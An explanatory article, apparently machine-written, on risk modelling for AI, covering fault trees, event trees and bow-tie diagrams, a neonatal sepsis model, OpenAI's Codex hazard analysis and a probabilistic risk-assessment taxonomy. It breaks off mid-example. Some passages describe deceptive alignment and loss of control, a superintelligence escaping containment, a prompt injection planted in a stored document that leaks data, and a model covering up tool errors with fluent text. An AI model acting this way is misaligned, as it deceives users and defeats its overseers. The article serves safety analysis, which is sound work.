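# Risk modelling for AI: tracing how a system comes to cause harm

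## What does a risk model add to a list of harms?

Risk modelling is the part of risk management in which analysts work out how a danger they have already identified could cause harm. A list of harms for an AI system might include "cyberattack on the power grid" or "missed diagnosis". A risk model describes how the system could lead to one of these harms, including who does what, what the AI contributes, what other conditions must hold, and which safeguards would have to fail. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long worked this way. The practice is still new in AI, and the people who write about it do not yet agree on how much the term covers.

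The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains the closest thing to an official definition of risk modelling. Companies that make general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) can voluntarily commit to the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its glossary defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might come about. According to the same entry, people often call this "threat modelling", but the drafters avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "threat modelling" only for cases where an adversary intends harm. This restriction is useful because plenty of AI harm involves no adversary.

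The Code's definition of risk modelling includes no numbers. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, use a wider definition that covers both building scenarios and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is, which the Code treats as two separate tasks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) places modelling earlier, as part of identifying risks. These sources divide the work into stages differently, but its order is much the same in each: naming the harm, tracing the ways to it, then judging how likely and how bad it is.

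### One harm, followed through

A widespread power cut could start with a phishing email, a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a malicious file.

Identifying this harm is the easy part. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and a company that signs the Code and makes such a model has to consider four risks: cyber offence, including attacks on critical infrastructure; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. At the end of this step, the company has recorded in a register that its model could help someone attack a power grid. That may well be true of every capable model on the market, and an engineer can't act on it.

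A risk model turns an entry in a list of harms into a sequence of questions. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, an AI model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes. Does anyone adapt it for attacks? If so, do existing defences detect the new method? If they don't, does the attacker get into critical infrastructure? Depending on the answers, the result is a minor disruption or a grid failure. Even this short sequence shows where somebody could intervene. The developer could make the AI model harder to misuse, and the grid operator could cut the connection between its office computers and its control room. The sequence also shows what somebody could measure. Campos and colleagues ask for discrete, measurable steps, such as a language model helping a criminal group discover vulnerabilities (software flaws that an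 attacker can exploit). A laboratory can test for that step, but not for "cyberattack" as a whole.

Estimation then attaches a probability and a severity to the harm. Under the Code, an estimate can be as rough as the word "moderate" or as exact as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Decision-makers can then compare the estimate with a limit. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit sounds high, but a list of harms alone gives no basis for debating it. If the estimate depends on one step that the analysts know almost nothing about, they go back and study that step.

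### The working vocabulary

A *pathway* is an ordered chain of events and conditions that ends in a harm, and a *scenario* is one pathway made concrete. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario must name the event or threat that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between in causal order (human actions as well as technical states), the points at which a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. "AI-written phishing leads to a power cut" is only a pathway. It becomes a scenario once the analyst specifies that a criminal group with no knowledge of the power sector sends the emails to a regional grid operator's maintenance contractors, two of whom can log in to the control network from home. A *barrier* is a safeguard that can stop the pathway at some step, such as a spam filter, a model's refusal to write the email, or a contractor who rings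 the office to check.

At the start of the pathway stands a *risk source*, which the Code defines as a factor that might give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with others. The Code has long lists of them, which the drafters describe as non-exhaustive, in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Offensive cyber skills; persuading or deceiving people |
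| Propensities | How the model tends to behave | "Hallucinating", or presenting falsehoods as fact; harmful resistance to changes in its goals |
| Affordances | What the model's set-up makes possible | Access to tools and other AI systems; running many copies in parallel |
| Context | The circumstances in which people use it | The number of users; the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it |

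The Code puts affordances and context in a single list, so the line between the last two rows is a matter of judgement. The phrase "in combination" is important in the definition. If an attacker can easily remove a model's guardrails, that matters little when the model has no dangerous skills, but much more when it is very good at breaking into networks and has a few million users.

The word *hazard* causes more confusion because authors use it in two ways. For Touzet and colleagues, a hazard is "the source of risk", so a dangerous capability would itself be a hazard. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) follows a safety engineering tradition in which a hazard is a state or condition of a system that could be a source of harm. Its example is a company repairing the roof of a house. The harm to avoid, which that tradition calls a "loss", is a worker's death, and the hazard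 is the possibility of a fall from a steep, bare edge. The company can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's, so this roof marks the boundary of the system under analysis. The hazard is the state of a person working close to an unfenced edge, rather than the roof or the worker alone. That state may last for weeks without anyone getting hurt, then lead to a fall when the tiles are wet.

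A risk source is a capability, propensity, affordance or circumstance, whereas a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under bad enough conditions. In the power-grid case, a model's skill at phishing is a risk source, and the hazard is that an intruder holds a working login for the control network.

### A warning system for premature infants

Rismani and colleagues also applied their method to a much smaller AI model, designed in the Netherlands to warn of late-onset sepsis in pre-term infants. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The late-onset form comes from bacteria in the baby's surroundings. Rismani and colleagues define it as starting after the first week of life, while Cabrera-Quiros, Kommers and colleagues use a threshold of day 3 in *Prediction of Late-Onset Sepsis in Preterm Infants Using Monitoring Signals*. Because its signs resemble those of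 other newborn conditions and laboratory tests tend to confirm it late, doctors often start antibiotics on suspicion. NL AIC, a Dutch AI coalition, reports in an account of a sepsis project at the university hospital in Utrecht that in 60% of cases doctors gave antibiotics as a precaution and the blood tests then came back negative. Unnecessary courses make the babies' lives worse and are associated with a greater risk of resistant bacteria.

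The model is simple. Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, built it from heart rate and blood oxygen, which hospital monitors already record, in 292 infants with late-onset sepsis and 1,497 without. They report results for logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. (Rismani and colleagues call it linear regression.) At the moment when doctors first suspected sepsis, the model scored 0.73, meaning it had a 73% chance of ranking a randomly chosen infant with sepsis above a randomly chosen infant without it. Guessing would score 0.5. In a simulation on past records, the model caught at least 47% of cases before any doctor had suspected them, while raising no more than three alarms a day. The researchers expected staff to stop paying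 attention if there were more.

The model only issues warnings, and clinicians decide whether to order a blood test and whether to treat. When Rismani and colleagues described it, the model was running in "shadow mode", meaning it produced predictions for research while doctors made diagnoses without it.

### What "systemic" means

The sepsis model cannot pose a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, although harm from the model could be systemic in another sense.

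Article 3(65) of the Act, which the Code reproduces, ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it. The European Commission (2025) shortens this definition to "risks from the most advanced models". It covers the danger that a leading chatbot helps a lone attacker make a chemical weapon, but not the mistakes of a program that reads heart rates in one neonatal ward, however many it makes.

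Economists mean something different by "systemic". In a systemic banking crisis, one bank fails, its creditors fail in turn, and the damage spreads to other institutions. AI could cause harm of that kind, for example if a faulty model at one firm fed bad data to its customers' automated systems. The Code lists "compounding or cascading", defined as the ability to trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions, as a contributing characteristic of systemic risks. But the essential characteristics come from the Act and don't include it, so a risk can be systemic in law without setting off a cascade.

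Safety engineers use the word in another sense, for harm that arises from interactions within a single system. Rismani and colleagues follow the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and surroundings, which nobody can find by inspecting the parts separately. For example, the sepsis model might raise a correct alarm, but a competent doctor who has answered a dozen false alarms that week might decide to wait an hour. The infant would then get antibiotics too late, even though the software worked as intended and the doctor's decision was understandable. The harm would be confined to the ward, and a search for a broken component would find none.

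### Why a capability test does not measure risk

Touzet and colleagues criticize most public attempts to estimate AI risks for stopping at measuring what models can do. They regard capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". These attempts leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose, and how a capability leads to damage.

Suppose a test finds that a model doubles the success rate of phishing emails, from 2 passwords per 100 emails to 4 (these figures are invented). An amateur who sends 50 emails gets two passwords instead of one. A criminal group that sends 10,000 gets 400 instead of 200. If the group's target also requires a second proof of identity at login, and this stops 99% of stolen passwords from working, the group gets into four accounts instead of two. The test result is the same in all three cases, but the attacker gains 1, 200 or 2 extra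 accounts. Severity also varies, since an account might give access to a bakery's mailing list or a grid operator's control room. Real attackers also learn, which this calculation ignores. Touzet and colleagues point out that the failure of the first hundred attempts shapes the next one, so an analyst who treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

Capability tests are still useful. If a model clearly cannot do something, it cannot cause harm through any pathway that requires that ability, at least until someone improves the model or finds a better way to prompt it. Under the Code, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on the relevant benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different scenario for the new model, and know of no change in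 its propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Scenarios also affect how the tests are designed. The Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the misusers in the relevant scenario could, so someone must first specify who those misusers are.

The sepsis model's 0.73 is the same kind of capability score. How many infants the model would save or harm depends on whether the doctor on duty already suspects an infection, believes the alarm, orders the test and starts the right treatment in time. The model gets the same score in shadow mode as it would in full use, but in shadow mode it neither helps nor harms any infant because no doctor acts on its alarms.

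## How does a fault tree trace a harm back to its causes?

Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works backwards. The analyst asks what would have to happen for that event to occur, asks the same about each answer, and stops at causes that need no further breakdown. For the Dutch sepsis model, the unwanted event could be an infected infant getting antibiotics too late.

Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 to help design reliable systems, and Boeing then made them a practical tool for aerospace (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *JFTA-Bench*). In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Critics later disputed the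 study's figures, but the method spread. The Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration now require fault trees, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), which sets out a formal logic for them.

### Gates and cut sets

The harm at the top of the diagram is the *top event*, and the causes at the bottom are *basic events*. *Gates* connect them. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything below it has happened. An OR gate passes it upwards if at least one thing below it has happened.

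Nicoletti and colleagues give an example from a fault tree for an oil and gas pipeline. One type of corrosion needs water AND an acid medium in the pipe. The acid medium can be hydrogen sulphide OR oxygen OR carbon dioxide.

A *cut set* is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. A *minimal cut set* is one that would no longer be enough if any event were removed. The corrosion example has three minimal cut sets, each consisting of water and one of the gases. Because water appears in all three, an operator can prevent the top event by keeping the pipe dry, without having to keep out all three gases. If a minimal cut set has only one member, that single failure is enough to cause the harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which combinations of causes to quantify and guard against first.

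The choice of gates matters as much as the list of causes. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree in which an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises an election through four causes: AI generates convincing fake media, human overseers fail to detect it, AI targets it at persuadable voters, and a platform's recommendation algorithm amplifies it. They put AND between the first two and OR before each of the others, without brackets to show how the causes group. On one reading, targeting alone is a minimal cut set, which makes little sense because there would be nothing to deliver. On another, the campaign needs fake media, failed detection and at least one of the two means of delivery. Reliable detection would stop the campaign only on the second reading.

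To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst usually assumes that the causes are independent, meaning that one of them happening makes the others neither more nor less likely. At an AND gate, the probabilities multiply:

P(all happen) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

At an OR gate, the analyst works out the chance that none of the causes happens and subtracts it from 1:

P(at least one happens) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

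If the causes cannot happen together, their probabilities at an OR gate simply add up.

### The sepsis model in full use

Suppose the hospital takes the sepsis model out of shadow mode, so that doctors see its alarms. The probabilities in this example are invented.

An infected infant gets treatment late if doctors get no useful warning from the model AND staff do not suspect the infection unaided. The first condition has two possible causes, joined by an OR gate. The model may miss the infection (probability 0.2), or a doctor may dismiss its alarm (probability 0.08, because the model raises alarms for the other 80% of infected infants and doctors dismiss one in ten). These cannot both happen for the same infection, so the probabilities add up to 0.28. If staff fail to suspect 30% of infections unaided, the AND gate gives 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084, so treatment comes late for 8.4% of infected infants.

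The tree has two minimal cut sets. Infections that the model misses and staff do not suspect account for 6 percentage points of the total, and dismissed alarms account for the other 2.4. A hospital that could afford to fix only one problem would therefore start with the infections that the model misses.

An *event tree* works forward through the same process. It starts from one *initiating event*, here the start of an infection, and branches wherever a barrier may work or fail. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch, then adds the results for branches that end in the same outcome. The phishing sequence that leads from a model's release to a grid failure is also an event tree.

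| After the infection starts | Treatment | Staff judge independently | Staff rely on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alarm, doctor acts on it | In time | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Doctor dismisses the alarm, staff suspect infection anyway | In time | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Doctor dismisses the alarm, staff suspect nothing | Late | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Model stays silent, staff suspect infection | In time | 0.14 | 0.02 |
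| Model stays silent, staff suspect nothing | Late | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| **All late treatment** | | **0.084** | **0.204** |

The third column reproduces the 8.4% from the fault tree. In the last column, staff have come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that the infant is well, so when the model gives no alert they fail to suspect 90% of infections instead of 30%. Treatment then comes late for 20.4% of infected infants (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.204).

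### What the assumption of independence hides

Without the model, staff would treat 30% of infected infants late. The same model prevents nearly three-quarters of these delays on the first set of figures and about a third on the second.

The fault tree could not show the difference because it had only one entry for staff, whatever the model did. The event tree has a separate staff entry on each branch, so the analyst can enter 0.9, but they still have to think of it. Data from shadow mode would give 0.3 rather than 0.9, because staff who never see an alarm cannot come to rely on it.

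Failures can also tend to occur together when staff and the model don't rely on each other. Suppose that a fifth of infections show only faint signs. The model misses all of these and no others, while staff miss 90% of them and 15% of the rest. Overall, the model still misses 20% of infections and staff 30%, so both entries in the original fault tree are correct. But treatment comes late for 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 19.2% of infants, more than twice the tree's figure.

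Engineers usually deal with this by adding a common-cause term. They give the shared cause, here a faint infection, its own basic event and connect it to both branches. The formal definition in Nicoletti and colleagues permits this, since an event in a "tree" can feed more than one gate. This works only for shared causes that someone has identified and can estimate. Any other shared cause that makes an AND gate's inputs fail together makes the gate's calculated probability too low.

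### Joining the two trees in a bow-tie

Analysts often combine fault trees and event trees in one model, for example by building a fault tree to estimate how likely each barrier in an event tree is to fail. A *bow-tie diagram* joins the two around one central event. The fault tree on the left shows the causes, with the barriers that could prevent the event. The event tree on the right shows the consequences, with the barriers that could limit the damage.

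Touzet and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram centred on the loss of effective human control over a powerful AI agent. The causes, on the left, include unexpected new capabilities, rapid self-improvement, and "deceptive alignment", in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals. The preventive barriers are adversarial testing, limits on computing power, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. The right side shows the consequences, in which the AI pursues its own goals and acquires resources, and the worst outcome is global catastrophe. An internationally agreed shutdown procedure, human oversight and a prepared incident response could still limit the harm.

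The layout makes it easy to see whether a developer has put all its effort into prevention. It also makes the barriers look more separate than they are. Human oversight is on the right of this diagram, where it has to work after humans have lost effective control. Whatever caused that loss, such as deception, may well defeat the oversight too. An analyst who assumed that oversight would succeed as often as it does with an obedient system would repeat the mistake in the sepsis tree.

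### A fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies the method to an event that has never happened. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett and Baum took the tree's structure from existing literature, especially Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

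Two branches meet at an AND gate under the top event. In one, an AI improves itself until it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world. In the other, it acts unsafely. Each branch needs three conditions:

- **The AI gains the advantage:** superintelligence through self-improvement is possible; someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process; and containment fails.
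- **The AI acts unsafely:** human attempts to make its goals safe fail; the AI does not make its own goals safe; and nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

All six conditions must hold, so blocking any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum break several of them down further. A seed AI could have a novel design or be an emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation has its own AND gate, since somebody would have to scan a brain, convert the scan to digital form and run the simulation. For unsafe goals, they combine three approaches to making goals safe with five ways for each to fail, such as a flawed theory, a coding error or sabotage. Each failure can happen before or during the AI's rapid self-improvement, which makes 30 basic events.

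Barrett and Baum also add five decision points, a convention borrowed from influence diagrams, with arrows connecting each choice to the events it might affect. The choices are to set up review boards for risky research, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine the AI, or have other AIs restrain it. Review boards, for instance, might have more influence over a large, dedicated project than over an AI that emerges from a network such as the internet. Barrett and Baum wanted the model to help governments, companies, funders and researchers see where they could intervene, which early signs to monitor, and which uncertainties matter most.

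They gave no probabilities and treated each event as either happening or not, because they judged many of the figures too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They weren't sure of all the gates either, and labelled two of them "AND/OR?". One of these joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI. If any one measure is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If all four measures are needed, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, which is an OR gate. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. The chance of unsafe goals is then 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Better estimates of the four probabilities would do little to settle the chance of unsafe goals while the gate is unknown.

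Dependence between conditions is a problem here too. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the last of the six conditions holds automatically once the AI has that advantage, and an analyst who gave it an independent probability of 0.5 would wrongly halve the estimated risk. Barrett and Baum offer the tree as a first version. It is useful as a map of the disagreements, but it doesn't support a numerical estimate of the risk.

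### Neural networks as basic events

Worked fault trees are hard to find for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Recent examples with numbers come from aircraft and cars, where engineers already used fault trees and now have to fit machine learning into them.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The top event is a malfunction of the alert. Aviation guidance allows a failure this minor at most once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier analysis assigned part of this allowance to sign detection, and Pai keeps that share, so the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

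The budget then becomes a requirement for the network. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. The fault tree represents this with a *voting gate*, which is triggered when at least a set number of its inputs occur. Pai requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images. If misses were independent between images, the chance of seven or more would be about 5 in 100,000 at that rate, well within the budget.

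But the images are successive frames of the same scene. If low sun hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. Pai accepts that the independence condition does not hold, but says the tree only sets requirements. Engineers must then test the finished system on realistic, correlated images. This approach is reasonable, provided nobody takes a 10% miss rate per image as proof that the whole system meets its target.

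Pai also corrects the earlier analysis, which had treated a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alert function. An alert system can be on and working but still not issue an alert.

In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) show how much a shared cause can change the results. Using illustrative data, they model one driving example both as a fault tree and as a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. In the example, a car has two different sensors, each with its own object-recognition software. One sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the other with dense traffic and long distances.

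The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the Bayesian network, dense traffic also makes it more likely that something blocks the view of an object, so it weakens both sensors. When the researchers rank the conditions by how strongly each affects the chance of missing an object, blocked views come third in the fault tree and first in the Bayesian network. Eliminating dense traffic would make a miss impossible according to the fault tree, but only 3.6 times less likely according to the Bayesian network. Part of this difference arises because the researchers also loosened the gates by a few per cent in the Bayesian network, so that causes no longer always produce their effects. Still, an engineer would choose a different problem to fix first depending on which model they used.

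### Can the causes of AI failures be listed in advance?

A fault tree contains only the causes that its makers thought of. Jackson and colleagues argue that fault trees suit nuclear and aerospace engineering, where analysts can specify and bound the ways a system may fail. The method suits the most advanced AI poorly, because these systems have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended environments.

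*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one set of hand-built cases from Who&When, a collection of agent failures, 45% of the failures ended with a crash in the model provider's content filter. The software around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. This was an ordinary software problem, but existing classifications of agent failures had no category for it, so an analyst who relied on them would have left it out of a fault tree. This is only one set of cases, and analysts can now add the crash to their trees.

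Working backwards shortens the list, because the analyst needs only the causes of one harm. Narrowing the system's use helps more. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that developers define the operating conditions for which they designed a system and assess its risks within those limits. A general chatbot has no such obvious limits, whereas the sepsis model covers only pre-term infants, uses two monitor signals and gives one type of warning. Barrett and Baum allow for missing causes by putting boxes labelled "other" throughout their tree. The boxes show that the list is incomplete, but nobody has a sound basis for assigning them probabilities.

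### Parts that neither work nor fail

Khlaaf's more basic objection is that fault trees and FMEA, a related method that lists how each part can fail, are unsuitable for AI because they come from hardware engineering. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically because of its design, so the same conditions produce the same error until somebody changes the design. A failure rate doesn't show what is wrong with that design.

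Pai offers a partial answer. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same response to the same image, so it does not fail at random. But the images it receives in use vary, and it will get some fraction of them wrong. That fraction can serve as a failure probability as long as the mix of images stays stable. The argument fails if the airport looks different in winter, and it fails badly if an attacker chooses the inputs, since an attacker will look for images the network gets wrong. It also does not address Khlaaf's point about diagnosis, because a 10% miss rate can go into a fault tree without anyone knowing why the network misses those signs.

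Language models can also fail in a way that looks like success. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automated tests. In the type of failure Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu is an independent researcher describing a single system, so the percentage may not apply to others.

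An analyst can still draw this as a tree, with an AND gate joining three events: the tool makes an error, the model covers it up, and the user believes the result. A tool error alone is not enough to cause the harm. The last two events are not independent, because a good cover-up makes the user more likely to believe the result.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) relaxes the rule that a failure always passes upwards. It extends a fault-tree model for autonomous systems that contain machine-learning components, so that a fault spreads along each connection with some probability. If every probability is 1, the model is an ordinary fault tree. The extension allows for partial dependence between parts, but it requires estimating a probability for every connection.

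### Order and feedback

An ordinary AND gate does not represent the order in which failures occur, but in a chain of language-model agents that order can determine the outcome. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how an agent typically accepts a flawed input from the previous agent, where a human colleague might have questioned it. Each later agent builds on the mistake, and a small early error grows into a system-wide failure. The same error in the last step would not spread this way because no later agent would build on it.

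Dynamic fault trees add gates that account for time. A priority-AND gate, for example, passes a failure upwards only if its inputs fail in a particular order. It could represent a doctor who dismisses a correct alarm because a dozen false ones came before it.

Feedback is harder to represent. Nicoletti and colleagues define a fault tree as a graph without cycles, so no event can be one of its own causes. On a hospital ward, false alarms might lead doctors to ignore the sepsis model, and the hospital might respond by making the model less sensitive. The model would then miss more infections, and doctors would trust it even less. An analyst can add this loop to a tree one round at a time, but must decide in advance how many rounds to include.

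## How are pathways traced forward from what a model can do?

Causal pathway analysis begins with risk sources, such as a model's skills or the tools it can use, and traces them forward to the harms they could cause. A fault tree works backward from a harm, while an event tree also runs forward, but from a single event, such as the start of an infection, rather than from a lasting ability that may never cause harm.

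A company that has just finished a new general-purpose model has good reason to start from the model's abilities, because it can test them but has no accident records to work back from. Tracing pathways forward is difficult because an ability such as writing code can lead to a very wide range of outcomes.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Codex was an early test of the approach. OpenAI made it by training a language model further on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Codex turned plain English descriptions into short programs. OpenAI published a summary of its hazard analysis of Codex in 2021, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the method.

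Engineers assessing a conventional machine can usually assume they know what it does and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It could often write a single function, but not software whose parts had to work together across several modules.

The team then looked for hazards in six areas: uses of the model, its alignment (how far its behaviour matches what users intend), the design of the product around it, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. For each hazard, they recorded what would trigger it and what would follow, so every entry is a short pathway.

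They sorted the harms into four kinds. "Direct harm" covers injury, damage to property or the environment, and violations of rights. The second kind is incitement, manipulation or radicalisation, and the third is discrimination. The last is "consequential error", where people or institutions make damaging decisions because of something the model told them. A separate scale measures severity:

| Category | What it includes |
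|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, irreversible damage to the environment |
| 2. Critical | Injury, manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential errors affecting many people |
| 3. Major | Injury to a few people, or consequential errors affecting a few |
| 4. Minor | Injury or error without long-term harm |

One flaw in the scale is that its top category, taken literally, includes all direct harm, which the team defines to include emotional injury and damaged property.

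Each hazard also gets a letter for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), because the team often lacked the data to calculate a probability. The number and letter together determine what the company should do. If a hazard is rated 2B, the company should stop operations and fix the problem at once. Upper management decides whether to accept a 2C risk, and a 1E risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it.

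One risk was that a malicious state or political group would give Codex a high-level description of a weapons system, Codex would write some of the software, and people would die. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 1E, meaning catastrophic but improbable, because their tests had shown that Codex could not handle a task that large. They proposed limiting how often people could use the model and how many helper functions it could write, and changed the rating to 3E, which lowered the severity but not the likelihood. This is odd, since such limits might make the weapon harder to build but would hardly make it less deadly.

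Another, much more ordinary risk begins when a programmer enters code that contains a small bug, and Codex continues it with further defects. The programmer accepts the suggestion, and the finished software exposes its users' private data. The team rated this risk 2B. Code-checking tools, extra training and better documentation lowered it to 2C, which still required a decision from upper management. The buggy code was rated more urgent than the weapon because it was far more likely.

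Because the weapons rating depended on what Codex could not do at the time, the team made repeated testing part of the safeguards. The rating doesn't apply to later coding models, which write much larger programs. Khlaaf and colleagues published only the most pressing hazards, so outsiders cannot check what else they considered.

### A systematic search for pathways

The Codex team chose six areas to search. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed breakdown of where to look. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear and aerospace practice of estimating how likely and how severe whole chains of events are. The researchers, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, give up some depth for breadth because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer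 to the wrong one.

Assessors fill in a workbook as they go through a taxonomy of "aspects" in four categories. Two of the categories, capabilities and affordances, also appear in the EU's Code. The third, domain knowledge, covers high-risk subjects such as biology or cybersecurity. All three contain risk sources. Pathways end in the fourth, impact domains, which covers individuals, society and the natural world. Unlike the Code, the taxonomy has no separate category for propensities, and it lists tendencies such as "persistence of intent" under capabilities.

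The published taxonomy divides the four categories into ten groups and about 60 aspects. Two further levels list clusters of hazards and individual hazards, and assessors add their own. For each aspect, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis", in which they imagine that only that aspect rises to the highest level plausible for the system, then ask what new harms become possible.

They also look for two kinds of hazard. A competence-based hazard arises when a system succeeds at something people do not want, as Codex would have done if it had written working weapons software. An incompetence-based hazard arises when a system fails at something people do want, as the sepsis model does when it misses an infection. Ordinary accuracy tests are good at catching failures, but harmful success is harder to look for because the system may break no specification. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harmful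 success to cause the larger harms. They also warn about mixtures, such as a system that plans well but foresees side effects poorly.

Codex's bugs are hard to place on either side of this division, because lack of skill doesn't fully explain them. In OpenAI's tests, when the prompt contained buggy code, the model wrote worse code than it was capable of writing.

### One pathway from end to end

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate their method with an AI system that looks up stored documents before it answers a question. The risk source is the system's capability to take in outside documents. This creates a hazard because an attacker could add a document that contains hidden instructions. The system processes and stores the document, and nothing further happens until someone later asks a routine question. The system then retrieves the document, treats the hidden text as an instruction, and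 forwards sensitive data to an outsider. The pathway ends in a breach of confidentiality, a harm in the impact domain of individuals' privacy and security.

The operator could add a barrier at any of these steps by screening documents before the system stores them, stopping the system from following instructions in retrieved text, or requiring a person to approve any message that leaves the organisation.

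The researchers recommend tracing pathways backwards as well. An assessor would start from the leaked data and ask what must be true for the leak to happen. The system must have access to the data, a way to send it out, and something that prompts it to do so. The prompt might be a stored document, a web page or an incoming email. The forward trace would have missed the last two because it began with stored documents. Screening documents would block only the first route, whereas requiring approval for outgoing messages could stop all three.

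For harms that spread further, Wisakanto and colleagues provide 26 "propagation operators" in seven categories. Each operator describes a way a risk changes as it passes through other systems or society. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased diagnoses ("skew"), and the small harms add up as more people use it ("accrual"). Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same patients fare badly everywhere ("correlation"). Medical practice then adapts to the systems and comes to rely on them ("entrainment"). The result is a public health problem, which an assessor who stopped after the first step would have recorded as some wrong diagnoses at one hospital.

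The operators are descriptions, despite their mathematical name. An assessor applying "correlation" considers whether many systems will make the same mistake, but the operator doesn't measure how much worse that would be. The researchers expect assessors to rely on structured expert judgement for most steps that pass through society.

### The formula and what it leaves out

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors break it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give this example, which they call simplified:

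P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the probability that someone misuses the capability, given that the model has it. This conditional form avoids the independence assumption that caused problems in the fault trees, as long as assessors estimate each step in light of the previous one.

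The formula covers only harm that comes from misuse. Suppose a factory considers using an AI model to write software for its machines, and analysts want the probability that someone is injured within a year. With invented figures, there are three ways this could happen:

- **The model can do the job and someone misuses it for sabotage:** 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- **The model can do the job and nobody misuses it, but a bug injures a worker:** 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03.
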